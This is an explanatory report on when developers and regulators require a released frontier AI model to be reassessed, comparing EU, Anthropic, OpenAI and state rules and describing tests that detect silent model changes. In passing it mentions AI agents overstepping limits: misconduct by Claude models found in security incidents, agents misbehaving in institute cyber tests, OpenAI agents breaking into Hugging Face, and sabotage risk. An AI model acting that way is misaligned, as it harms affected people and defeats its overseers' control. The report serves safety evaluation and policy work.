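# When to Reassess a Released Frontier AI Model

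## What a safety assessment covers and how a released model changes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Before release, the developer usually tests whether the model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the developer updates the model, gives it more computing time and connects it to new tools, while customers and outside researchers put it to uses that nobody tried beforehand. Eventually the original assessment no longer describes the product people are using, and someone has to decide whether to repeat it.

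### How developers build, test and release a model

A model's core is its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its neural network affect one another. Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a very large amount of text, images and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then prepares the model for use through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Next, the developer builds the model into a system that people can use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and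 other software. After release, the developer keeps making updates, often through more fine-tuning, which avoids repeating pre-training in full.

A model version is one fixed set of weights. A product name can refer to different versions over time. For example, "latest" may point to one version in March and another in May.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could contribute to severe harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or automated AI research. Some evaluations use exam questions. In others, the model tries to break into a practice network, or researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, an effort called elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the usual methods,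 including better prompts, tools, fine-tuning and more inference compute, which is the computing power a model uses while answering. Testers may also switch off the safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine, though some companies have since revised their policies. In the version METR quoted, OpenAI's policy placed its "High" level for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives a novice with basic technical training enough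 help to create a known threat. No test measures that directly, so somebody must judge what score on questions and tasks would mean that a novice could create such a threat with the model's help. This judgement is often uncertain. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

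The developer then needs a safety justification, a written argument that the model's risks are acceptable under stated conditions. The idea comes from the safety cases used in older industries. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts, and the standard definition requires evidence that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The argument therefore applies only to a particular setting, and a new setting needs a new argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope matters most after release, because it states which later changes the argument already covers and which require a new one.

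Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case as an illustration, without claiming that it would be sound for a real model. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. The scope includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompts and surrounding software, plus the gains from additional training using over 10% of the pre-training compute. Once the model's gains exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case.

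Developers publish much of this in a system card, a document describing a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some call it a model card.

### The deployed configuration

Suppose a developer fully assesses a model, M, in March. M solves 80 (40%) of 200 cyber test tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a practice server. The developer concludes from this and other evidence that M is below its cyber threshold, writes a safety justification and releases the model. The March weights are now M's reference version, the last fully assessed version, with which the developer compares later ones.

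The 40% score depends on more than the model's weights. The same weights would score differently with another prompt or a larger computing budget. The developer assessed a deployed configuration with seven parts, and customers receive that same configuration.

| Part | What it is | M in March | A change that leaves the name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets | The March version | The developer trains M further and swaps in the result |
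| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message | A short, general text | A new line tells M to keep its answers brief |
| Inference settings | Choices about how the model runs, above all how much inference compute it may use | A fixed limit on computing per task | The limit rises tenfold |
| Tools | Programs that the model may call | A program that runs code | M gains a web browser |
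| Scaffold | Software around the model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes or work with other instances | A simple loop around a single instance | Several instances of M divide up the work |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitoring that block or flag misuse | A filter against requests for help with attacks | The developer loosens the filter after complaints about false alarms |
| Access rights | Who may use the model, and in what ways | Customers use M on the developer's servers and cannot train it | Customers may fine-tune M |

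Changes of this kind are routine. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three that Anthropic made to its programming tool, Claude Code, within six weeks in 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, so the models spent less time thinking. On 26 March it shipped a change to save computing in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug kept deleting the models' earlier reasoning at every later turn, and users found the models forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, which reduced the quality of the code. The model names users saw, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, stayed the same throughout. All three changes made the product worse and gave no reason to fear a new danger, but a developer can just as easily raise reasoning effort, which might make a model more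 capable.

A developer can also give new weights an existing model's name. Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April 2026 that went to a limited group of partners. People who relied on benchmark results from the early version concluded that Mythos Preview was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, which was true only of that version. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran both versions on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The early version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the success rate doubled, but the newer version also completed a second simulation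 that no earlier model had completed.

Two closely related products can differ in their safeguards and in who can use them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only, for defensive security work, and without the safety classifiers (automatic filters) that it builds into the generally available Fable 5. An assessment of Fable 5 that relied on those classifiers would be of little use in judging the risk from Mythos 5.

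A thorough assessment tests a model both as ordinary customers will receive it and as a determined attacker might equip it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating an update in the configuration that the developer will deploy, since retained memory, tool policies and workflows can change behaviour while the weights stay the same. An attacker may add other tools and software, and one company policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to preparing the model for testing with the tools and scaffolding that such a person might use. Some results can therefore come from a configuration that nobody sells. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that two models whose agents misbehaved in the institute's tests were in such configurations.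 These results still matter, but the developer has to justify any conclusions it draws from them about the product on sale.

### Three ways an assessment goes out of date

A model may need reassessment because it has changed, because its use or surroundings have changed, or because new evidence shows that the original assessment was wrong. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) suggested new risk assessments after fine-tuning or new access to tools, and when new information might change the earlier result. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of a voluntary EU code that covers the most advanced models, gives the fullest current account of when to reassess. Its grounds for updating a model's safety report fall into the same three categories.

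Changes to the model are the most familiar case, if "model" means everything the developer controls. New weights for M count, and so does a higher computing limit or the addition of a web browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent capability gains had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A developer can apply both to a model that is already released. Changes to the scaffold, the software around the model, are easy to overlook because they can extend what an unchanged model can do without any new training. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that reassessment mostly follows training events, such as the end of a post-training run.

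A model's use and surroundings can change even if the developer does nothing. A customer might connect M to the controls of a power station. Someone might publish a free scaffold that makes M far better at finding software flaws, or a defence the developer relied on might stop working. A safety argument based on how people use a model weakens when they start to use it differently. The evidence in Anthropic's April risk report on Mythos Preview, for example, included a section on deployment and usage patterns (Anthropic, 2026).

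In the remaining case, M and its surroundings are just as they were in March, but people know more. For example, a researcher might show that the March weights solve many more than 80 of the tasks with a cleverer prompt, which would mean M was always more capable than its developer believed. Similarly, in 2026 an investigation of security incidents found misconduct by Claude models that was more serious than anything in Anthropic's earlier system cards. Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of it, and added new tests. A faulty test has wider consequences than new weights for M, because it puts in doubt the assessment of every model whose release depended on it, not only M's.

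The last two cases are not always distinct. If a scaffold that appears in June raises M's score, one could call that a change in M's surroundings or argue that competent testers would have built the scaffold in March. The developer has to reassess M either way, but the second reading also gives the developer a reason to review how it tests everything else.

A model can change without invalidating its safety justification. The EU code requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, incomplete elicitation and people getting around safeguards. Developers must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. A small improvement in M may fit well inside the margin, in which case the March decision stands.

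### The two errors

A trigger is an event or measurement that obliges a developer to test a released model again. Current rules and company policies name specific triggers, but with any set of triggers, a developer may retest when nothing important has changed or fail to retest after an important change.

A full reassessment repeats the whole risk assessment, including expert testing and a new decision on whether the risk is acceptable. A needless one takes specialists away from models that may be more worrying. It also delays the update, which harms safety as well as business if the update repairs a weak safeguard. The EU code reduces this work somewhat, since developers need not repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

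The opposite error leaves a model in use with safeguards that suit a weaker one. M might cross its cyber threshold in June while its developer, customers and the authorities still rely on the figure from March. The damage is sometimes irreversible, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

A rough calculation helps in weighing the two. Let *p* be the probability that a change has pushed M's risk beyond what its justification allows, *d* the probability that a reassessment would reveal this, *L* the expected harm that the discovery would prevent, and *C* the cost of reassessing, delay included. Reassessment is then worth its cost when

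*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

If *C* is $1 million, *L* is $1 billion and *d* is one half, the developer should reassess whenever *p* exceeds 0.2%. These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate *L* for a real model with much confidence. But the example shows that when the possible harm is very large, even a small chance that a change matters can justify the expense. Good tests also matter, because if *d* is low, the developer pays for a reassessment and learns little from it. The developer bears most of *C*, but much of *L* would fall on other people, so a company that counts only its own costs will tend to reassess too rarely.

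The developer must estimate the remaining term, *p*, before it has done the full work. A screening test, a quick and mostly automated check, can help it decide whether a full reassessment is necessary. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure based on the share of requests on which the old and new versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering or refusing. A difference does not prove harm, since the update may be an improvement, and the measure misses changes in the content of answers. Quick checks can also miss a change that matters. Before Anthropic added the line about shorter answers to Claude Code, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. The company ran a broader set of evaluations only after users had complained, and one of them showed a drop of 3%.

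## Which changes current rules and company policies treat as triggers

Rules and company policies list events after which a developer has to test a released model again. The EU's code of practice and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI have the most detailed lists, while laws in California and New York contain a single trigger.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) combines frequent light tests with an occasional full assessment. Companies sign it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act.

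Under Measure 1.2, the developer runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life at trigger points it chooses. It may define these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances (roughly, the tools and permissions a model has). It must describe and justify its choice in its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages risk. M's developer, for example, might rerun its 200 cyber tasks every month and whenever it doubles the computing limit. If test results, user reports or incidents are worrying, the developer must test more widely or start a full assessment.

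If a full assessment finds the risks unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and begins again. The code requires such an assessment before a model's first release, and again whenever the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its safety justification. Measure 7.6 gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions under which the developer said its justification would fail has come about.
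- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances have changed materially or are about to, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute.
- People's use of the model, or the way they build it into other systems, has changed materially or is about to.
- Serious incidents or near misses have occurred, involving this model or a similar one.
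- New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate. For example, evaluation methods may have improved a great deal, or the old tests may no longer tell the developer much about the real world.

Oddly, the list omits failing safeguards, even though the code names them as a reason to review the developer's overall framework. The gap may not matter much in practice, because a developer whose justification depends on a filter should have listed the filter's failure among its own conditions, and the code would then require the developer to act.

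The deadline depends on who caused the change. If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the full assessment and update its report before offering the changed version on the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" from when it learns of the problem. Suppose M's developer plans to add a web browser in May. It must first decide whether the browser materially changes M's capabilities and, if so, complete the assessment before releasing it. Then in June an outsider publishes a free scaffold with which M solves 110 tasks. Nobody could have assessed that in advance, so a looser deadline is understandable. But M is already on sale, and a slow response exposes people to the most risk in this case. The developer must restrict or withdraw M if it finds the risk unacceptable, but it may not find that out until the end of the assessment.

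There is also a fixed timetable. For its most capable models on the market, a developer must give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, an updated report at least every six months, with a full assessment behind it. The code waives this duty in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
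- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed one, a status with its own criteria.

Under the first of these exceptions, an unchanged model can go years without a scheduled review, even if testers have become much better at drawing out what models can do. That would leave only the general duty to respond when something undermines the justification. Scheduled reviews also stop for a model that newer ones have overtaken, no matter how many customers still use it.

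### Anthropic's move away from fixed intervals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, began with triggers that needed little interpretation. Version 1.0, published in September 2023, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so if a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, each operation counts double. The three-month limit covered gains from fine-tuning and new tools, which the compute measure did not capture.

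The fourfold step made sense only in combination with a buffer. Suppose a test shows that a model is safe and would remain so with up to *b* times its effective compute. If the next test comes after an increase of *k* times, no model can pass the danger point untested as long as

*k* ≤ *b*.

Anthropic set *k* at 4 and aimed for a *b* of 6. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence in any case. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. But without a reliable value for *b*, there is no particular reason to test at four times the compute rather than at two or ten.

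The fixed schedule also caused problems. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In version 2.0 of its policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush this work. In the earlier calculation, this means fewer reassessments but a higher *d*, the chance that each one detects what it is meant to detect. That tradeoff seems reasonable if models change slowly, but less so if they change every few weeks.

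Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 as version 3.0. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version that Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no compute interval for testing. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that was publicly released as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The schedule doesn't depend on releases, so several new models may appear between two reports.

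Two further rules cover models that need prompt analysis. When Anthropic releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis. These risks are chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with extensive access might sabotage the work people rely on it to do. For a model used only internally, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those it has analysed.

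Anthropic's rule is to compare a model with every model it has analysed in public, so small improvements add up until it publishes a new analysis. If a company compared each version only with the one before, it could make a long series of small improvements without ever reaching a "significant" one. Under Anthropic's rule, though, an analysis in a system card is enough to reset the comparison.

The weaker point is that the rule applies when Anthropic deploys "a model". If M belonged to Anthropic and its computing limit rose tenfold, the company could reasonably say that it had deployed no new model, and it might not cover the change until the next Risk Report, up to six months later. Even then the change might get little space, because the policy lets Anthropic analyse similar models together. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Mythos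 5 and a model called only "Model 2", and covers the remaining models together in a section of about a page.

Anthropic treats changes to safeguards differently. It commits to either maintaining its safeguards as described in its Risk Report or tracking notable departures, which it generally reports in the next edition. It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. A developer following this policy could therefore loosen a filter months before reporting the change.

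### OpenAI's covered deployments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of which dates from April 2025, takes the capability thresholds as its starting point. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could come about and how well the company's protections would prevent it. Section 3.2 gives four examples of what the framework covers:

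- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- any agentic system, including a significant one for internal use, that substantially advances the frontier of capability
- any significant change in the conditions under which OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding important features, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) whose capabilities increase by an unexpectedly significant amount.

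A footnote narrows the last of these. If a model has not crossed OpenAI's "High" threshold, the company's distilled, fine-tuned or quantised versions of it (quantised versions store the weights less precisely) ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

This trigger is circular, because an incremental update comes under the framework if it has made the model unexpectedly capable, but somebody has to test the update to discover that. The framework requires its standard automated tests only for deployments that it covers. OpenAI probably tests every incremental update in some way, but the framework does not commit it to any particular check.

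Suppose M had already reached the High threshold for cybersecurity and had a Safeguards Report that dealt with the risks. Because of the focus on thresholds, an update could then make M considerably better at attacking networks without requiring a new assessment, as long as M stayed below the next threshold, Critical, and the report still applied. This is sensible if the safeguards work equally well against a stronger model, but it is a serious omission if they were only just adequate for the old one.

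Of the texts considered here, OpenAI's is the most explicit about access, because its testing is meant to approximate what an attacker could get out of the model. An attacker with the weights can train the model, which isn't possible through a chat window alone, so OpenAI says that testers should fine-tune a model before its weights are released. If an earlier assessment assumed that no one could train the model, it is no longer sufficient once people can.

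When it is unclear whether the framework covers a deployment, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides. Covered models go through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may be near a capability threshold. The group can then conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper work such as expert testing.

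OpenAI's framework covers new evidence about an unchanged model in less detail. OpenAI treats any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do, and commits to following new techniques and reassessing its evaluations "as needed". It also commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but sets no deadline for either commitment.

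### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A substantial modification therefore triggers a new report, but it triggers an assessment only if the developer needs one to summarise.

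California's statute does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must instead explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification qualifies as substantial. Two companies could therefore lawfully reach opposite conclusions about the same change to similar models. New York's RAISE Act, which amendments brought close to California's law, imposes the same kind of duty for new and substantially modified models.

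A company may also use one standard for the law and another for its own policy. Anthropic deals with California's SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so "significantly more capable" in its Responsible Scaling Policy need not mean the same as "substantially modified" in the law.

### The triggers compared

| Event | EU code | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
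| New or further trained weights | Full assessment if the change is material | Separate analysis if "significantly more capable" | Every new frontier model; updates with an unexpectedly significant gain | Report if "substantially modified" |
| More inference compute | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| New tools or features | Additional tools named | Not named | Significant new features named | Not named |
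| Fine-tuning access or released weights | User access may trigger light tests | Not named | Both named | Not named |
| Weaker safeguards | Only through the developer's own conditions | Noteworthy changes reported, generally in the next Risk Report | Review if evidence shows a failure | Not named |
| New uses by customers | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Incidents | Named, including near misses | Not named | Only as evidence about safeguards | Duty to report, not to retest |
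| Better tests or elicitation | Named | Not named | Reassessment of evaluations "as needed" | Not named |
| Passage of time | Six months, for the most capable models | Three to six months, for all public models | Periodic deeper tests, no interval | Yearly review of the framework, not of each model |
| Training compute | Optional trigger for light tests | No interval since the 2026 rewrite | Not named | Decides which models the law covers |

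"Not named" means that the document does not list the event as a trigger, though a broad phrase may still cover it. For example, a tenfold rise in M's computing limit could count as a significant change in deployment conditions under OpenAI's framework if the company chose to read it that way.

Outsiders can check the last two rows fairly easily, given a date or a compute figure. Almost everything else depends on how the developer interprets a word such as "materially", "significantly" or "substantially" when judging its own product. A company with an incentive to reassess too rarely also has an incentive to interpret these words narrowly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on a Risk Report, and at OpenAI, the company's leadership makes the final decisions with advice from its safety group. The EU code adds some outside scrutiny,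 since the AI Office receives the reports and can judge whether a company has met its obligations. But the office is unlikely to see a report on a change that the developer considered immaterial.

A developer can make its judgement easier to check by committing in advance to specific conditions, for instance in the list of failure conditions that the EU code calls for. M's developer might write that the justification no longer holds if M solves more than 100 of the 200 cyber tasks in any configuration on sale. The question of whether M has changed "materially" would then have a definite answer, at least for this risk. However, the code does not require numbers, and a developer could technically comply with much looser conditions.

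Edits to the system prompt are not a trigger on any of these lists, although the EU code requires developers to include the prompt in their reports. The lists also leave out several instances of a model working together and the failure of someone else's defence, such as a laboratory's checks on who orders dangerous materials. In the EU, such a failure would count as a trigger if the developer had listed it beforehand.

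Small changes that accumulate are a harder case. If ten updates each let M solve two more tasks, its score rises from 80 to 100, though no single update looks material. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy addressed this directly by counting six months' accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation as a reason for a new assessment. The regular reviews in Anthropic's current policy and the EU code have a similar effect, and Anthropic's comparison with models it has already analysed also helps. OpenAI's framework and the state laws leave it to the developer to notice the accumulation.

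### Why training compute misses many updates

Training compute appeals to rule writers because a developer can estimate it before training a model, and a number of operations is much harder to dispute than whether a model is dangerous. But most of the changes to a released model in the table involve no training. M's new web browser, higher computing limit and loosened filter would not change its training compute.

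Further training adds to the total, but often by a small proportion. Suppose the developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train M and then uses a tenth as many, 6 × 10²⁴, for reinforcement learning with cyber tasks. The total rises to 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 1.1 times the original. A rule that required new tests after a fourfold increase would not apply until the total reached 2.4 × 10²⁶. The total is the same whether M now solves 85 of its tasks or 150. Anthropic's old measure of effective compute could in principle have accounted for this difference, but only if someone first measured how much more capable the training had made M, in which case the capability test would already have shown the change.

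In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use pre-training loss, among other measures, to set agreed limits on development. This loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after pre-training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but does not reflect reinforcement learning, which happens after pre-training.

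According to figures from Kaplan's post in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137, while o3 scored 149 with a loss of about 0.902. A rule requiring new tests whenever loss fell substantially would have required them for GPT-4.5 but not for o1, although o1 scored higher.

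The figures are strong evidence against a trigger that covers only pre-training. They are weaker evidence against one that counts all training compute, because loss and compute are different measures and such a rule would at least include the reinforcement learning. The objection to that rule, based on the arithmetic above, is that the extra operations may be few while the gain is large.

A compute threshold can also exclude a model from a law altogether. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Kaplan's post, which disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that figure, even counting post-training, and that in many cases "they used considerably less". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said some of these models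 had advanced the frontier of capability, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). One reader of backslashN's post pointed out that "most" is consistent with the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more.

California's wording on substantial modification does not apply to a model below the threshold, however much the developer changes it. M would be outside the law both before and after its extra training. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had already left one serious case unregulated, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

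Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research. A threshold of 10²⁵ would bring M under the law, but M's developer would still have to test the model's abilities before it could tell whether the extra training had substantially modified the model.

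## Detecting unannounced changes to a deployed model

Most of these rules rely on the developer to notice and report that a model has changed. Outsiders rarely see a frontier model's weights or the computers that run it. If M's developer swapped in new weights, customers could judge only by M's answers. Researchers have built statistical tests that can detect such a change from the answers, in some cases for less than a dollar a year. These tests could also help developers, who sometimes take weeks to find accidental changes to their own models.

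### Silent changes and version pinning

A developer can serve new weights under an existing product name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in the API (the interface other software uses to send requests to a model). The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

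Other unannounced changes involve no new training. A developer can rewrite the system prompt in minutes and affect every conversation at once. A company that serves a model can quantise the weights to save computing power, though this may make the answers worse. The serving software, which routes each request to a computer and turns the model's probabilities into words, can also develop a fault, which nobody can announce until someone discovers it.

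The usual protection is version pinning. A customer requests a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and the developer promises to keep serving that version under that name. Pinning also helps safety work, because if an outside laboratory tested a pinned March version of M, someone else could repeat the tests on the same weights in June.

Pinning the weights doesn't stop the serving software from going wrong. Pins also expire, and in 2023 OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months. Even a name with a version number can be redirected to a different model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that on 29 January 2026 Together AI, a company that serves other developers' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together recorded the switch in its public changelog, but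 anyone who hadn't read it could have kept using the old name without realising the model had changed.

### Changed behaviour and changed capability

In 2023 many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The study compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. The June version appeared to be much worse at saying whether a number such as 17077 was prime. It also produced code that ran without editing less often than the March version did.

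Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, on the site AI as Normal Technology, that a change in a model's behaviour is not the same as a change in its capability. All 500 numbers in Chen and colleagues' test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In most cases, neither version was checking for divisors. In the coding test, the June version had started adding other text around its programs, and Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the programs were correct.

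A later version of the study covers composites as well as primes, and reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. This drop is harder to dismiss as a change in how the model guesses. However, the June version also tended to ignore the instruction to reason step by step, so a better prompt might have recovered some of the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor had also used unusually hard composites, excluding any with a factor below 30.

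One reason to expect a model's capabilities to stay roughly constant after release was that capabilities come from pre-training, while fine-tuning mostly affects behaviour. That reason is weaker now that developers get much of their progress from post-training. The distinction between capabilities and behaviour still matters for safety. For example, an update might lower a model's score from 80 tasks to 50 by making it refuse more often, but an attacker who got round the refusals would have as much help as before.

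### Comparing two sets of answers

Two models can get the same benchmark score with quite different answers, so scores are a crude way to detect a change. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves. A model chooses its words partly at random, which means that even an unchanged model will answer the same prompt differently each time, and the test has to allow for this. It works as follows:

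1. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts, such as short extracts from Wikipedia for the model to continue, and collects about ten answers to each from a trusted reference. This may be a set of published weights or the same service at an earlier date.
2. The auditor collects the same number of answers from the service under test.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word).
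4. The program averages these counts within the reference answers (*a*), within the new answers (*b*) and between the two sets (*c*), and calculates *a* + *b* − 2*c*.
5. It then shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and repeats the calculation. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

Suppose two answers from the same model share 12 tokens on average. If the model has not changed, *a*, *b* and *c* are all about 12 and the result is close to zero. If an answer from one set shares only 9 tokens on average with an answer from the other, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

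Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had deliberately altered. With ten answers per prompt, it detected quantisation and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%, though it was much weaker when the quantisation was mild. It always detected when one model had been replaced by another, except between some closely related Llama models, where it succeeded about three times in four. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts were Wikipedia extracts. Fine-tuning on one subject evidently affects a model's answers on others, which helps an auditor who doesn't know what a developer has changed.

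In summer 2024, the researchers then audited 31 endpoints run by nine companies, each endpoint being one company's service for one of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test should wrongly flag an unchanged endpoint no more than 1% of the time, so chance would account for fewer than one of the eleven. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers did not share their results with any of the companies before publication.

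For a closed model such as M, outsiders have no published weights to compare with, so they need answers collected from M before the change, preferably at the time of the assessment.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Collecting 250 answers every hour soon becomes expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost about a thousandfold. Their program sends a model the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens). These fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, so the program averages several readings for each token, measures how far the averages have moved, and shuffles the readings to judge whether the movement is more than noise.

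This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Over more than four months, the team monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies and found 37 suspected changes. It used a strict threshold for counting a change but had no independent record to check its findings against. When it asked four companies about earlier cases, two did not reply and two declined to give details. None of the suspected changes occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open-weight models. The results are therefore better evidence about companies that host open models than about the developers of frontier models.

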